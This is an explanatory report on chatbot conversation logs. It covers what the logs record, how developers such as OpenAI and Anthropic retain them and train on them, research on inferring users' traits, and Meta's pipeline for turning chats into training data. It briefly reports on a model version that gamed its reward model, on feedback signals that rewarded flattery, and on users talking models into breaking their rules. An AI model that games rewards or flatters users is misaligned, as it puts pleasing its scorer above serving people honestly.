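# Conversation Logs and the Power They Give AI Developers

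## What chatbot logs contain and how they can give power

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are software trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. The user types or speaks a request, called a prompt, and the model writes its reply on computers controlled by the company that runs the chatbot. The company therefore receives the whole exchange and normally keeps a copy. This copy, called a conversation log, contains the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies, along with attached files, times, account details and reactions.

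A large part of the world's population now has such a record. OpenAI told reporters that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that more than 100 million of them pay, according to a Bloomberg story summarized on 3 December 2026 in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The weekly figure was 900 million in February. Google counts more than 1 billion people using its Gemini app each month, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Many people use both services, so the two totals overlap.

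People ask chatbots for help with homework and spreadsheets, and they also ask about illness, debt, faith and divorce. A company that holds records of these conversations may be able to do things that would be impossible without them.

### What one exchange leaves behind

Dana, an invented user, is a bookkeeper in Leeds with a free ChatGPT account. At 11.40 one evening, Dana starts a nine-minute conversation by uploading a photo of a hospital letter and asking what "lesion" means and whether an employer can demand to see the letter. The first reply seems cold, so Dana presses the thumbs-down button and asks for a gentler one. A few messages later, Dana mentions not sleeping and asks for help wording an email to a manager.

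The log obviously contains the text and the photograph, but OpenAI also collects much more. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the version that applies in Britain, lists most of it.

| Part of the log | What Dana's nine minutes add |
|---|---|
| Text and files | The prompts, the replies, and the letter with whatever name, clinic and date it shows |
| Account details | Name, contact details, date of birth, any payments |
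| Time and place | 11.40 pm, the internet address of the connection, and from that address the rough area |
| Device | Type of device, operating system, browser |
| User signals | The thumbs-down, the request for another reply, the features Dana used |
| Advertising data | Adverts that Dana saw, hid or clicked, and perhaps purchases that advertisers report to OpenAI |
| Safety flags | A score from an automatic filter, if a message sets one off |
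| Derived data | A note such as "waiting for biopsy result, worried about job" |

User signals are recorded reactions to a reply, and they can give the company more than the user intends. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the policies of several chatbot companies as of autumn 2025. At OpenAI, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down allowed the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, kept the scores from its safety filters for longer than the flagged prompts themselves.

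Users are least likely to think of derived data. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, draws facts and summaries about a user from past conversations and uses them in later ones. Users ask for some of these memories. Others come from a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which picks useful information out of the chat history, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that the summary a user can inspect may leave things out. If Dana deleted the conversation the next morning, the note about the biopsy might remain.

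### Why a chat can reveal more than a search

Search engines have kept logs for over two decades, but chatbot logs can contain more context. If Dana had typed "lesion meaning" into Google, Google would have learned only that Dana was interested in a medical word. The chat also contains the letter, the job, the sleeplessness and the worry about a manager. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that this is typical, because a dialogue can draw out more context than a search box or a form, and users add documents, images and voice recordings. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said in Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* that the more a system knows about someone, the more natural its next request for a private detail will feel.

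A log can also give away things that the user never stated. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how far this goes. They paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and to report their age, gender and country. Across 1.24 million messages, a language model found personal information in 34.5%. Most of it concerned work and education, habits, or mood. Direct statements of age or gender were rare. (The instructions for sorting the messages told the model to assume that a question was about the person asking unless the message clearly indicated otherwise, so the share may run high.)

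For the main experiment, they removed every message in which a user openly identified themselves, such as by writing "as a 25-year-old woman". They then gave the remaining messages from 1,057 histories to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model anyone can download, and asked it to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket.

Zaman and Garimella scored the guesses with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. For women, precision (P) is the share of people the model labels as women who are women, and recall (R) is the share of women whom the model labels correctly. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and F1 reaches 1 only if the model makes no mistakes of either kind. The researchers computed F1 for each group and averaged the results, weighting by group size.

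| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Conventional machine learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model typically needed only the first 5% of a history to settle on the right country or gender. The country score looks the most impressive but needs some discounting, partly because Brazilians write in Portuguese, which nearly gives the answer away. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its detector of names and places removed them from the text or only counted them. If they stayed in, a mention of Lagos, for example, would make the task much easier. On age, the language model barely beat the older method.

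The model tended to err by attributing technical questions to men and fluent English to Americans. It correctly identified only half of the women and about half of the Pakistanis, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A company that acted on such guesses would expose personal details about some users and misjudge others.

A chatbot developer learns little from guesses about these three traits. OpenAI, for example, already has Dana's date of birth and rough location. Outsiders who receive logs without names attached, such as researchers or opposing lawyers, have the most to gain from guessing the traits, and the study suggests that de-identification (removing names and other identifying details) protects users from them less than it seems to. A developer would gain more from traits that no sign-up form asks about. Zaman and Garimella had the model guess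 some of these for 212 of the Indian participants. From their chats, it scored 0.78 on education, 0.71 on religion, 0.56 on income and 0.52 on vote in the 2024 general election.

The same 212 people had also donated their Google and YouTube histories. Chats predicted age, education and voting better, searches predicted religion and income better, and the two were about even on gender. With so few people, gaps of a few hundredths mean little. The common belief that chats reveal more than searches is plausible for circumstances and worries, like Dana's, but the two look about equally revealing for demographic traits. The participants were younger and more comfortable with technology than their countries' populations as a whole. A stronger model than Llama might also do better.

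A single conversation can sometimes reveal a lot about a user. In the worst case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one conversation about mental health. OpenAI states in its *US privacy policy* (2026) that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about its users, but holding the text still gives it the ability to do so.

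### Consumer, business and API use

Dana has a consumer account, and the terms differ for other kinds of use. An employer can buy a shared workspace for its staff. A company can also build a chatbot into its own product through an API (application programming interface), which lets its software send prompts to the developer's model and receive replies. People using that product may not know whose model is answering, and the company that built it can keep its own log.

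OpenAI's privacy policies do not cover content it handles for business customers, which is governed by contracts. Some of these contracts provide for zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI does not store the customer's prompts and replies. By default, OpenAI does not train on chats from business, education or healthcare workspaces. It may train on chats from personal accounts if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. When Mireshghallah and Li checked, OpenAI's default was the same for paid and free personal accounts. On workplace accounts, the employer's administrators can read what staff write.

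Most chatbot users are consumers. In February 2026 OpenAI had about 9 million paying business users, roughly one for every hundred people who used ChatGPT in a week. API use is very large by volume of text. Google's API traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute in autumn 2026, according to Rijo, or about 46 trillion a day. Business and API logs may hold valuable trade secrets, but developers have promised these customers to do little with them. Developers have much more freedom to use logs from personal accounts.

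### Four routes from logs to leverage

Leverage here means something a developer can do to or for others because it holds logs that they do not. If ChatGPT could talk Dana into buying an insurance policy just as well without having seen any earlier chats, OpenAI would have a worrying power of persuasion, but that power would not come from the logs. Knowing Dana's rough location doesn't give OpenAI leverage either, since every website Dana visits can work it out too. Logs can plausibly give developers leverage in four ways.

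**Better models.** Developers can learn where their models fail from millions of thumbs-downs and rephrased questions. They can also use this feedback in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, which shapes how it answers. King and colleagues found in 2025 that all six of the large American developers they studied appeared to train on users' chats by default. Dana's conversation alone is almost useless for this purpose, and the developer doesn't need Dana's name. The advantage a developer gains from these logs depends on whether competitors can get equally good data in some other way.

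**Influence over users.** A chatbot with a record of someone's worries could use it to sell them things or persuade them. In Europe, OpenAI already uses past chats to choose adverts for people on its free and cheapest paid plans, if they consent. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to personalise adverts, although Axios reports that the company excludes sensitive subjects such as health, politics and religion. Knowing more about a person may not make a chatbot much more persuasive, and experiments are the way to find out.

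**Users who find it hard to leave.** Memory saves Dana from explaining the same circumstances in every conversation. It also makes it harder for users to move to another service, because they would have to put in extra effort or accept lower quality. Leaving gets harder as memory improves, and OpenAI reports that its system's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report. However, ChatGPT users can export their history, and a competitor's chatbot might be able to use the exported file instead.

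**Evidence that states and litigants want.** A chat log is a dated account in the user's own words, sometimes of what the user was planning, so police, prosecutors and lawyers in civil cases have reasons to ask for it. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI, which the *New York Times* was suing, to preserve chats that users had deleted. The court or the government holds much of the power in such cases, but the developer still decides what to store, which demands to contest and what to hand over without being asked. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with authorities if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken the law or its own terms.

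Removing names from logs would barely affect model training, but it would do much more to hinder personal influence, memory and evidence, uses that depend on knowing whose log it is.

### The claim that nobody governs this

Critics of the industry often describe this leverage as ungoverned. Axios makes the milder claim that "few rules directly govern" a chatbot that uses what someone has confided to keep them talking or change their mind. King and colleagues blame the lack of a comprehensive federal privacy law in the United States, which leaves developers with few barriers to building on chat data.

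A chat log is personal data, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see, delete and move such data. California and other American states have their own privacy statutes. One could therefore argue that the law already protects Dana well, and that Dana has not yet used the available rights.

The reply defeats the claim in its plainest form but is weaker against two narrower complaints. First, Zaman and Garimella, drawing on the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argue that data protection law covers what people hand over but offers almost no protection against what a company infers from it. Second, a right that belongs to one person is poorly suited to limiting an advantage that comes from holding a billion people's logs at once. Dana can have the hospital letter deleted, but that does not reduce the lead over competitors that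 the developer has already built from everyone's chats. The claim to test is therefore that existing rules govern the records themselves but do not limit much of the power developers gain from them, and the answer may well differ from one route to power to another.

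## What companies keep, for how long, and who can read it

Dana could find out what happens to the hospital letter by reading OpenAI's descriptions of its own practices, but few people read such documents. King and colleagues at Stanford University cite research suggesting that it would take a person hundreds of hours to read the privacy policies they encounter online. The group read such documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

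### Twenty-eight documents from six developers

All six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which they set up to share safety practices, and by some estimates they account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to anything that covered the chatbot. They then opened a new account with each service and collected the documents shown during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. This produced 28 documents, and OpenAI had spread its practices over at least six of them.

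The researchers sorted the contents by hand because they did not trust a language model to be accurate, and a second team member checked each person's work. They took most of the headings from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which binds all six companies, and added others for practices the law does not mention, such as training on chats.

King and colleagues' best-known finding, that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, is better supported for some companies than for others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the window of its chatbot, Nova, warning that the company might review and keep conversations to improve its services, including AI models. Their comparison table marks Amazon "Not Specified". Several of the others wrote only that they "may" or "could" train on chats. The researchers take this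 to mean that a company does so unless it expressly rules it out, which is a reasonable guess about firms that are short of good text.

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some ordinary chats with no end date. Meta promised only that it would keep information no longer than it needed to run its products, obey the law or protect its interests. According to the researchers, all six companies appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

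The researchers concluded that four of the six companies appeared to train on minors' chats. Google said it would use chats from teenagers aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 but did not explain how they handled these users' chats, so the researchers inferred that the chats were used for training like everyone else's. The paper contradicts itself on Amazon, since its comparison table records no accounts for teenagers. Microsoft collected teenagers' chats but promised not to train on them. Anthropic accepted only adults and did not check ages before opening an account, though it may now ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI now lets a parent with a linked account control whether a teenager's chats are used for training.

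The study also found that Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI reserved the right to use them. Only Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from chats before training, and blurred faces in pictures. The researchers acknowledge that other companies may do the same without mentioning it.

King and colleagues call their work a snapshot, and several companies rewrote their policies during the study. They also left out model cards, the technical documents that developers publish with a new model, because they reasonably assumed that ordinary users would never look there.

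### Settings and time limits by company

A retention period is the time a company keeps a log before deleting it or cutting its link to the user. OpenAI's current rules are in three help pages, *Data controls in ChatGPT*, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's are in *How long do you store my data?* and *Is my data used for model training?* For Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, the best comparisons are by King and colleagues and by Mireshghallah and Li, and they are at least a year old. Neither group covered DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. A dash marks a point on which they reported nothing.

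| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default? | Opt-out | Period for ordinary chats | After the user deletes a chat | Chats the user has rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (late 2026) | Yes | Switch in settings, for new chats only | Until the user deletes them | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI may train on the whole chat despite an opt-out |
| Anthropic (2026) | Yes, unless the user declines when asked | Switch in settings, for old and new chats | In training systems, up to 5 years | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 5 years, and Anthropic may train on them |
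| Google (2025) | Yes, for adults | Yes, through the account's activity page | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses | Up to 2 months, and 6 for backups; chats seen by reviewers stay for 3 years | Up to 3 years, unlinked from the account |
| Meta (May 2025) | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta needs them | – | Not specified |
| Microsoft (May 2025) | Yes, except for under-18s | Yes | Limited, length not reported | – | Not specified |
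| xAI (autumn 2025) | Yes | Switch in the settings of X | – | Models already trained on the chat do not change | Permanent once xAI has trained on them |

The exceptions to the standard retention periods matter more than the periods themselves. Suppose Dana deletes the conversation the next morning. It disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The photograph of the letter may remain, because ChatGPT can save uploaded files separately and deleting a chat does not delete a saved file. OpenAI may also keep a copy of the conversation if it has already de-identified it and detached it from the account. In its US privacy policy, OpenAI links this exception to users who allow training on their chats, and it gives no end date for such copies. The training setting therefore also affects how completely a user can delete a conversation.

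Switching the setting off also does not cover every use. OpenAI has separate controls for voice conversations and for the working files that its coding tool, Codex, can access. A person who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to set the preference in each browser. Members of OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes, which give vetted people more freedom to do sensitive security work, cannot opt out for sessions under those programmes. OpenAI says it needs the material to guard against cyberattacks.

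When a user turns training off, Anthropic stops using both their earlier and new chats for future training, while OpenAI promises this only for new ones. Neither company can remove a chat from a model already trained on it.

Both companies also keep the data they need to enforce their rules. When an automatic filter flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the filter's score for up to seven. It may also train its safety models on the text, regardless of the user's choice about training. OpenAI may keep material from banned accounts even after the user asks for it to be deleted. Mireshghallah and Li object that the companies do not publish the criteria their filters use. A novelist who asks about poisons therefore cannot know whether the chat falls under the 30-day limit or the two-year one.

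### Anthropic's move from opt-in to opt-out

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the six companies that trained on a consumer's chats only if that person had opted in or had reported the material to the company. On 28 August 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic announced that it would ask everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. New users would choose while signing up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up window. Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September and then, according to its log of *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, until 8 October. After that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Business, government and education customers were exempt, as were people using Claude through the API.

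Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. It did ask every user, but it set the answer to "yes" beforehand. The law firm Goldfarb told its clients in *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that Anthropic could now train on their data unless they opted out in the pop-up or in their settings. Wheeler (2025) recorded the same reversal in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms.

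For people who leave the setting on, Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to up to five years. The longer period applies only to new chats and old ones that the user resumes, and Anthropic keeps these chats in de-identified form. Since it also promises that deleting a chat will keep it out of future training, it presumably has some way to match the stored copy to the original. Anthropic gave only a general reason for the five years, that it helps with model development and safety.

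According to Anthropic's current help page, the company clears a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. Its announcement, and most accounts of it, instead describe 30 days as the retention period for users who decline. The help page gives no fixed limit for a chat left in the history, so for a person who never deletes anything, accepting or declining may affect what Anthropic can do with the text more than how long the company keeps it.

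The change did shorten one retention period. In mid-2024 Anthropic kept chats for ten years if users had rated or reported them, and it now keeps those chats for five.

### Why the default matters more than the option

Every developer in the table except Meta offered some way to refuse training, but how much this protects users depends on how many of them use it. Suppose a service has a billion users and one in twenty ever changes the setting. The developer could train on the chats of 950 million people if training were on by default, but only 50 million if it were off by default, even though users would have the same choice in both cases.

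The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and good numbers are scarce. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. In 2024 the company received 751,976 requests worldwide to delete data and 1,633,986 requests for a copy. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025. Even if it had only a third as many in 2024, there would have been about one deletion request for every 300 users. Requesting deletion takes more effort than turning off training, and the user loses something by it, so the share who turn off training may well be higher, but it would have to be very much higher to change the conclusion.

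King and colleagues argue that people seldom change defaults without a clear prompt, especially when the setting has no visible effect on the screen. They also object that OpenAI's label for the switch, "Improve the model for everyone", makes users feel guilty about refusing. By their reasoning, Anthropic's pop-up should lead more users to refuse than a switch they have to find themselves. The share of Claude users who declined would help show how much the preset answer mattered.

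One argument for training on chats by default is that too few people might volunteer, since those who don't share their chats still benefit from a model that other people's chats have improved. Anthropic adds that the data makes its safety filters better at catching scams and less likely to flag harmless conversations. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic applies these arguments to its business customers, who are exempt by default. These customers have lawyers and can take a large contract elsewhere, and they get the setting that King and colleagues want lawmakers to require for everyone.

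### Beyond the chat window

Axios reported that two developers extended their data collection beyond conversations in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced Computer History, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. Google announced that it would train its AI systems on photos and other material that people upload through Search, unless they opt out. Computer History would reveal far more about any one person, but Google's change may well affect more people, including some who have never used a chatbot. For example, someone who uploads a photo of a rash to Search to find out what it is could be supplying training data.

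Other expansions of data collection have drawn less notice. Anthropic can train on data it collects when a person uses Claude in the Chrome browser, but not on the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies something from them into the chat. OpenAI may collect browsing data from users of Atlas, its browser. If a user connects their phone's contacts, OpenAI uploads the address book and checks which of those people already use its services, so its records include people who never agreed to this.

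Companies with many products can also combine chats with other data they hold. King and colleagues found that Microsoft trained on data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and users' interactions with its adverts, and that Meta used posts, photos and captions but excluded private messages. In *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Jennifer King describes a hypothetical case in which a person asks a chatbot for heart-friendly recipes, the company's systems class that person as medically vulnerable, adverts for medicines follow, and an insurer eventually learns of it. King gives no example of this happening. The step to the insurer is the most doubtful, as OpenAI, for one, states that it does not sell data or share conversations with advertisers.

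### Staff, contractors and strangers

People read some of these conversations. OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside service providers to view users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or fix faults, handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It also sends selected portions to service providers, where people label or grade them for training. OpenAI requires these firms to keep the material confidential, restricts access to those who need it, and logs each access. It advises users not to enter anything sensitive that they would not want someone to review.

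Anthropic's account is harder to piece together. One help page says that by default employees cannot see conversations, except when a user submits a chat as feedback or when staff review chats to enforce the usage rules. *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a third exception, which lets a small number of staff involved in training see the chats of people who leave the training setting on. Anthropic detaches the email address and other account identifiers before any such review and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive details. Still, a user who read only the first page would wrongly think there were just two exceptions.

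Detaching an account from a conversation does little to hide the writer's identity if the text reveals it. Dana's letter includes a name and a clinic, and a contractor who opened the file would see both. King and colleagues cite *Business Insider* reporters who spoke to contract workers reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbot. The workers said they routinely had access to details that identified users, and the reporters were able to identify at least one person from the material the workers shared.

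In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position, in an American court, accusing OpenAI of misleading people about how private their chats are. They allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI can answer part of this by pointing out that its published policies already discussed human review when the Stanford team read them in 2025. But the Stanford team found much of the important information in secondary pages that a reader of the main privacy policy could easily miss. If the case goes ahead, much may depend on whether a disclosure that few people find amounts to consent.

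People whom no company policy authorises can also read chats. OpenAI once let search engines index conversations that users had shared by link, but withdrew the feature after a public outcry. Amazon did much the same with shared Nova chats, though it left out users' names. Mireshghallah and Li mention more than 370,000 Grok conversations exposed through public links, and over 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details for sale on criminal marketplaces. Anyone who buys working login details can read that account's whole chat history.

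### What a policy cannot show an outsider

A privacy policy lists what a company allows itself to do, but not how often the company does it. OpenAI's help pages give no figure for how many conversations people read or what share is used in training, so users cannot check the "millions" in the lawsuit against anything OpenAI has published. King and colleagues found no detail in any company's policies on how it stores and processes chats, or on when, if ever, it separates them from users' identities.

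Deletion is also hard to verify. Dana can see a conversation disappear from the screen but cannot confirm that it left OpenAI's servers 30 days later. Even a company that intends to keep its promise may be unable to. OpenAI had told users that it permanently removed deleted conversations within 30 days, but a court order overrode that policy.

The terms also change. Anthropic lists seven sets of changes between December 2024 and July 2026, some trivial. King and colleagues note that most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary pages, where they often put the rules on training and human review. The company holding the logs may change too. OpenAI's US policy allows it to pass personal data to a successor in a reorganisation or a bankruptcy.

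## How conversations become training data

Users can read in a privacy policy that a company may train on their chats, but not how the training works. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta published an unusually full account of how it built the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose Meta model, and produced 15 versions between January 2024 and spring 2025. It developed the first seven mostly with internal testers. The characters opened to the public on 29 July 2024, and the last eight versions drew on real conversations.

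People use these characters for entertainment and company, and Meta's stated goal was to get users to chat more. OpenAI rewards ChatGPT for several things, including correct, safe and helpful answers, so its training process must differ in the details, but the main stages are the same.

### Choosing the conversations

Meta's users produce far more conversations than the team could use for post-training, so the team filters them first. Software discards unsafe material and checks for high-risk identifiers, to keep identifying information away from annotators and out of the training data. If the same filter covered the work of the contractors who spoke to *Business Insider*, it missed a good deal of that information.

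Next, the team removes near-duplicates. A small model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The team groups the embeddings and prunes those that lie close together. If ten thousand people ask a character for a joke about Mondays, only a few of those requests remain.

The team then adjusts the mixture so that at least 10% of the sample is opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no single character supplies more than 3%. Meta also balances the sample by language, region, conversation length and the user's purpose.

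Paid annotators then read the selected conversations. An annotator sees the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more possible next replies. They may answer questions about a reply, rank two replies by how engaging they are, or rewrite a bad one. They always check whether the character refused for no good reason and whether it fell back on a stock phrase. Other annotators chat with a character and judge its replies as they go.

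Meta generates many of the competing replies anew, so annotators often compare text that the original user never saw. The log provides a real situation for the model to respond to, and annotators paid by Meta judge the replies.

### Scoring replies

Annotators cannot rank every reply a chatbot might give, so Meta uses their rankings to train a reward model, which scores replies automatically. Suppose a user tells a character, a retired sea captain, that their dog has died. One reply asks what the dog was like, the other lists five tips for coping with grief, and the annotator picks the first. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

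loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which can be read as the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would prefer the chosen reply. If the model scores the question about the dog at 1.3 and the list at 0.5, the gap is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. If further training widens the gap to 2.0, the loss falls to 0.13.

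| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Implied probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (wrong order) | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The loss is steepest when the model ranks two replies in the wrong order, so training concentrates on its mistakes. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Scores can therefore be compared between replies to the same message but not between conversations. Meta ran into this problem when it looked for difficult conversations by picking those with the lowest scores. Long conversations scored low for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the method selected four times too many role-play and romantic chats. The team switched to choosing messages where several candidate replies received widely different scores.

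A trained reward model predicts only imperfectly what people find engaging. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it matched their choice 71% of the time, compared with 67% before training. Reward models also go out of date. One trained on annotations up to September 2024 picked the annotators' choice in 72.5% of that month's pairs but only 57.5% of December's (guessing would score 50%). Old conversations are therefore much less useful, and a developer needs a steady supply of recent ones.

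### Predicting whether the user will write back

Unlike the annotators' judgments, users' reactions are free. Meta trained a second set of models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, "love" reactions, and written comments, and on whether they kept chatting.

To predict the last of these, the team built a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. Each reply in the logs is labeled 1 if the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and 0 if not. The classifier reads the conversation and the reply and outputs a probability. If it predicts a 70% chance that the user will write back and the user does, the loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36. If the user doesn't, the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. Over many examples, the classifier learns which kinds of reply keep users in the conversation. Ordinary logs already record the times needed for the labels, so users don't have to press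 a feedback button. The same method would work for any outcome a company can record, including a sale.

The label is crude, however. In Dana's nine-minute conversation about the hospital letter, every reply but the last would have counted as a success, including the cold one that got a thumbs-down. A clear answer that let Dana go to bed after two minutes would have counted as a failure. The assumption makes more sense for a character that people talk to for fun.

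Nie and colleagues found the other signals unreliable too. Users tended to leave useful clarifying questions unrated and give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups came to favour long replies over questions. Users also pressed the button at the end of a chat, when the character was thanking them and wishing them good night, which rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could score well just by recognising the kind of conversation.

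The team concluded that it should not train the chatbot directly against these signals. The annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. Of the signals, Meta used only the thumbs-up and ten-minute predictions, as extra scores when choosing examples.

### From scores to a new version

Meta chooses those examples by rejection sampling. A model writes several replies to a message from real traffic, the reward model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if it passes a threshold. Some of the replies come from a version with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 70-billion-parameter version that serves users can learn from the larger model's best replies.

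Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the chatbot to imitate the selected replies, which are mixed with safety examples and Llama's original training material. A short round of training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies fixes urgent safety or style problems. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new replies to real messages, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

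Before replacing the old version, Meta compares it with the new one in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one or the other. Each group typically receives 10% of traffic for seven days. "Breadth" is the average share of days on which a person used the characters. "Depth" is the amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at all. If the average active user sent 50 messages a week, a 19.4% gain in depth would raise that to about 60. Meta then releases the winning version, and people's conversations with it start the next cycle.

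By Meta's count, seven of the eight versions deployed after launch beat the existing one, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The figures for individual versions are more uneven.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | How often the reward model preferred its replies to the old version's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
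| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

The two record gains came from different versions. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both measures by more than chance could easily explain. Version 8 counts among the seven successes even though its breadth fell slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. Version 9's entire gain, a 1.7% increase in breadth, came from adding image generation, not from learning from conversations.

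Version 12 failed because it had learned to produce replies that suited the reward model better than they suited users. Meta concluded that the reward model should prefer a new version's replies less than 65% of the time, and reports that later versions stayed within this limit. But version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, reached 68.1% by Meta's own figures, so the threshold looks more like a rough warning than a tested rule.

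These tests compare whole versions, so they cannot show how much users' conversations contributed. Meta came closer to measuring this by training the same model on messages from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. The newer messages produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. That is a large effect for a change in data alone, but it measures the value of recent logs over old ones, and Meta had both. The experiment does not show whether this advantage keeps rivals behind.

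Although Version 7 was more engaging than the model Meta started from, it solved 50.5% of the problems on a standard mathematics test, down from 68.0%, and lost 19 points on a programming test.

### Learning from users' reactions alone

Other researchers have tried to do without the paid annotators. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in what users type, such as "great job" or "no, I meant the other file". They used two public collections of logs. WildChat's users received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS's users came to compare chatbots.

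The researchers read 109 conversations closely and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. In conversations like these, a classifier that counted every further message as a sign of satisfaction would often be counting complaints. The praise was also suspect, because the messages that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS many praised replies went to users who had talked the model into breaking its rules.

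The researchers then trained two small models on 20,000 conversations per method and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on part of WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The average scores for Vicuna-7B with the WildChat logs were as follows (higher is better).

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
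| Encourage praised replies, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| A stronger model's answers to random messages | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| A stronger model's answers to messages whose first reply drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, with the complaint shown to the stronger model | 6.86 | 23.4 |

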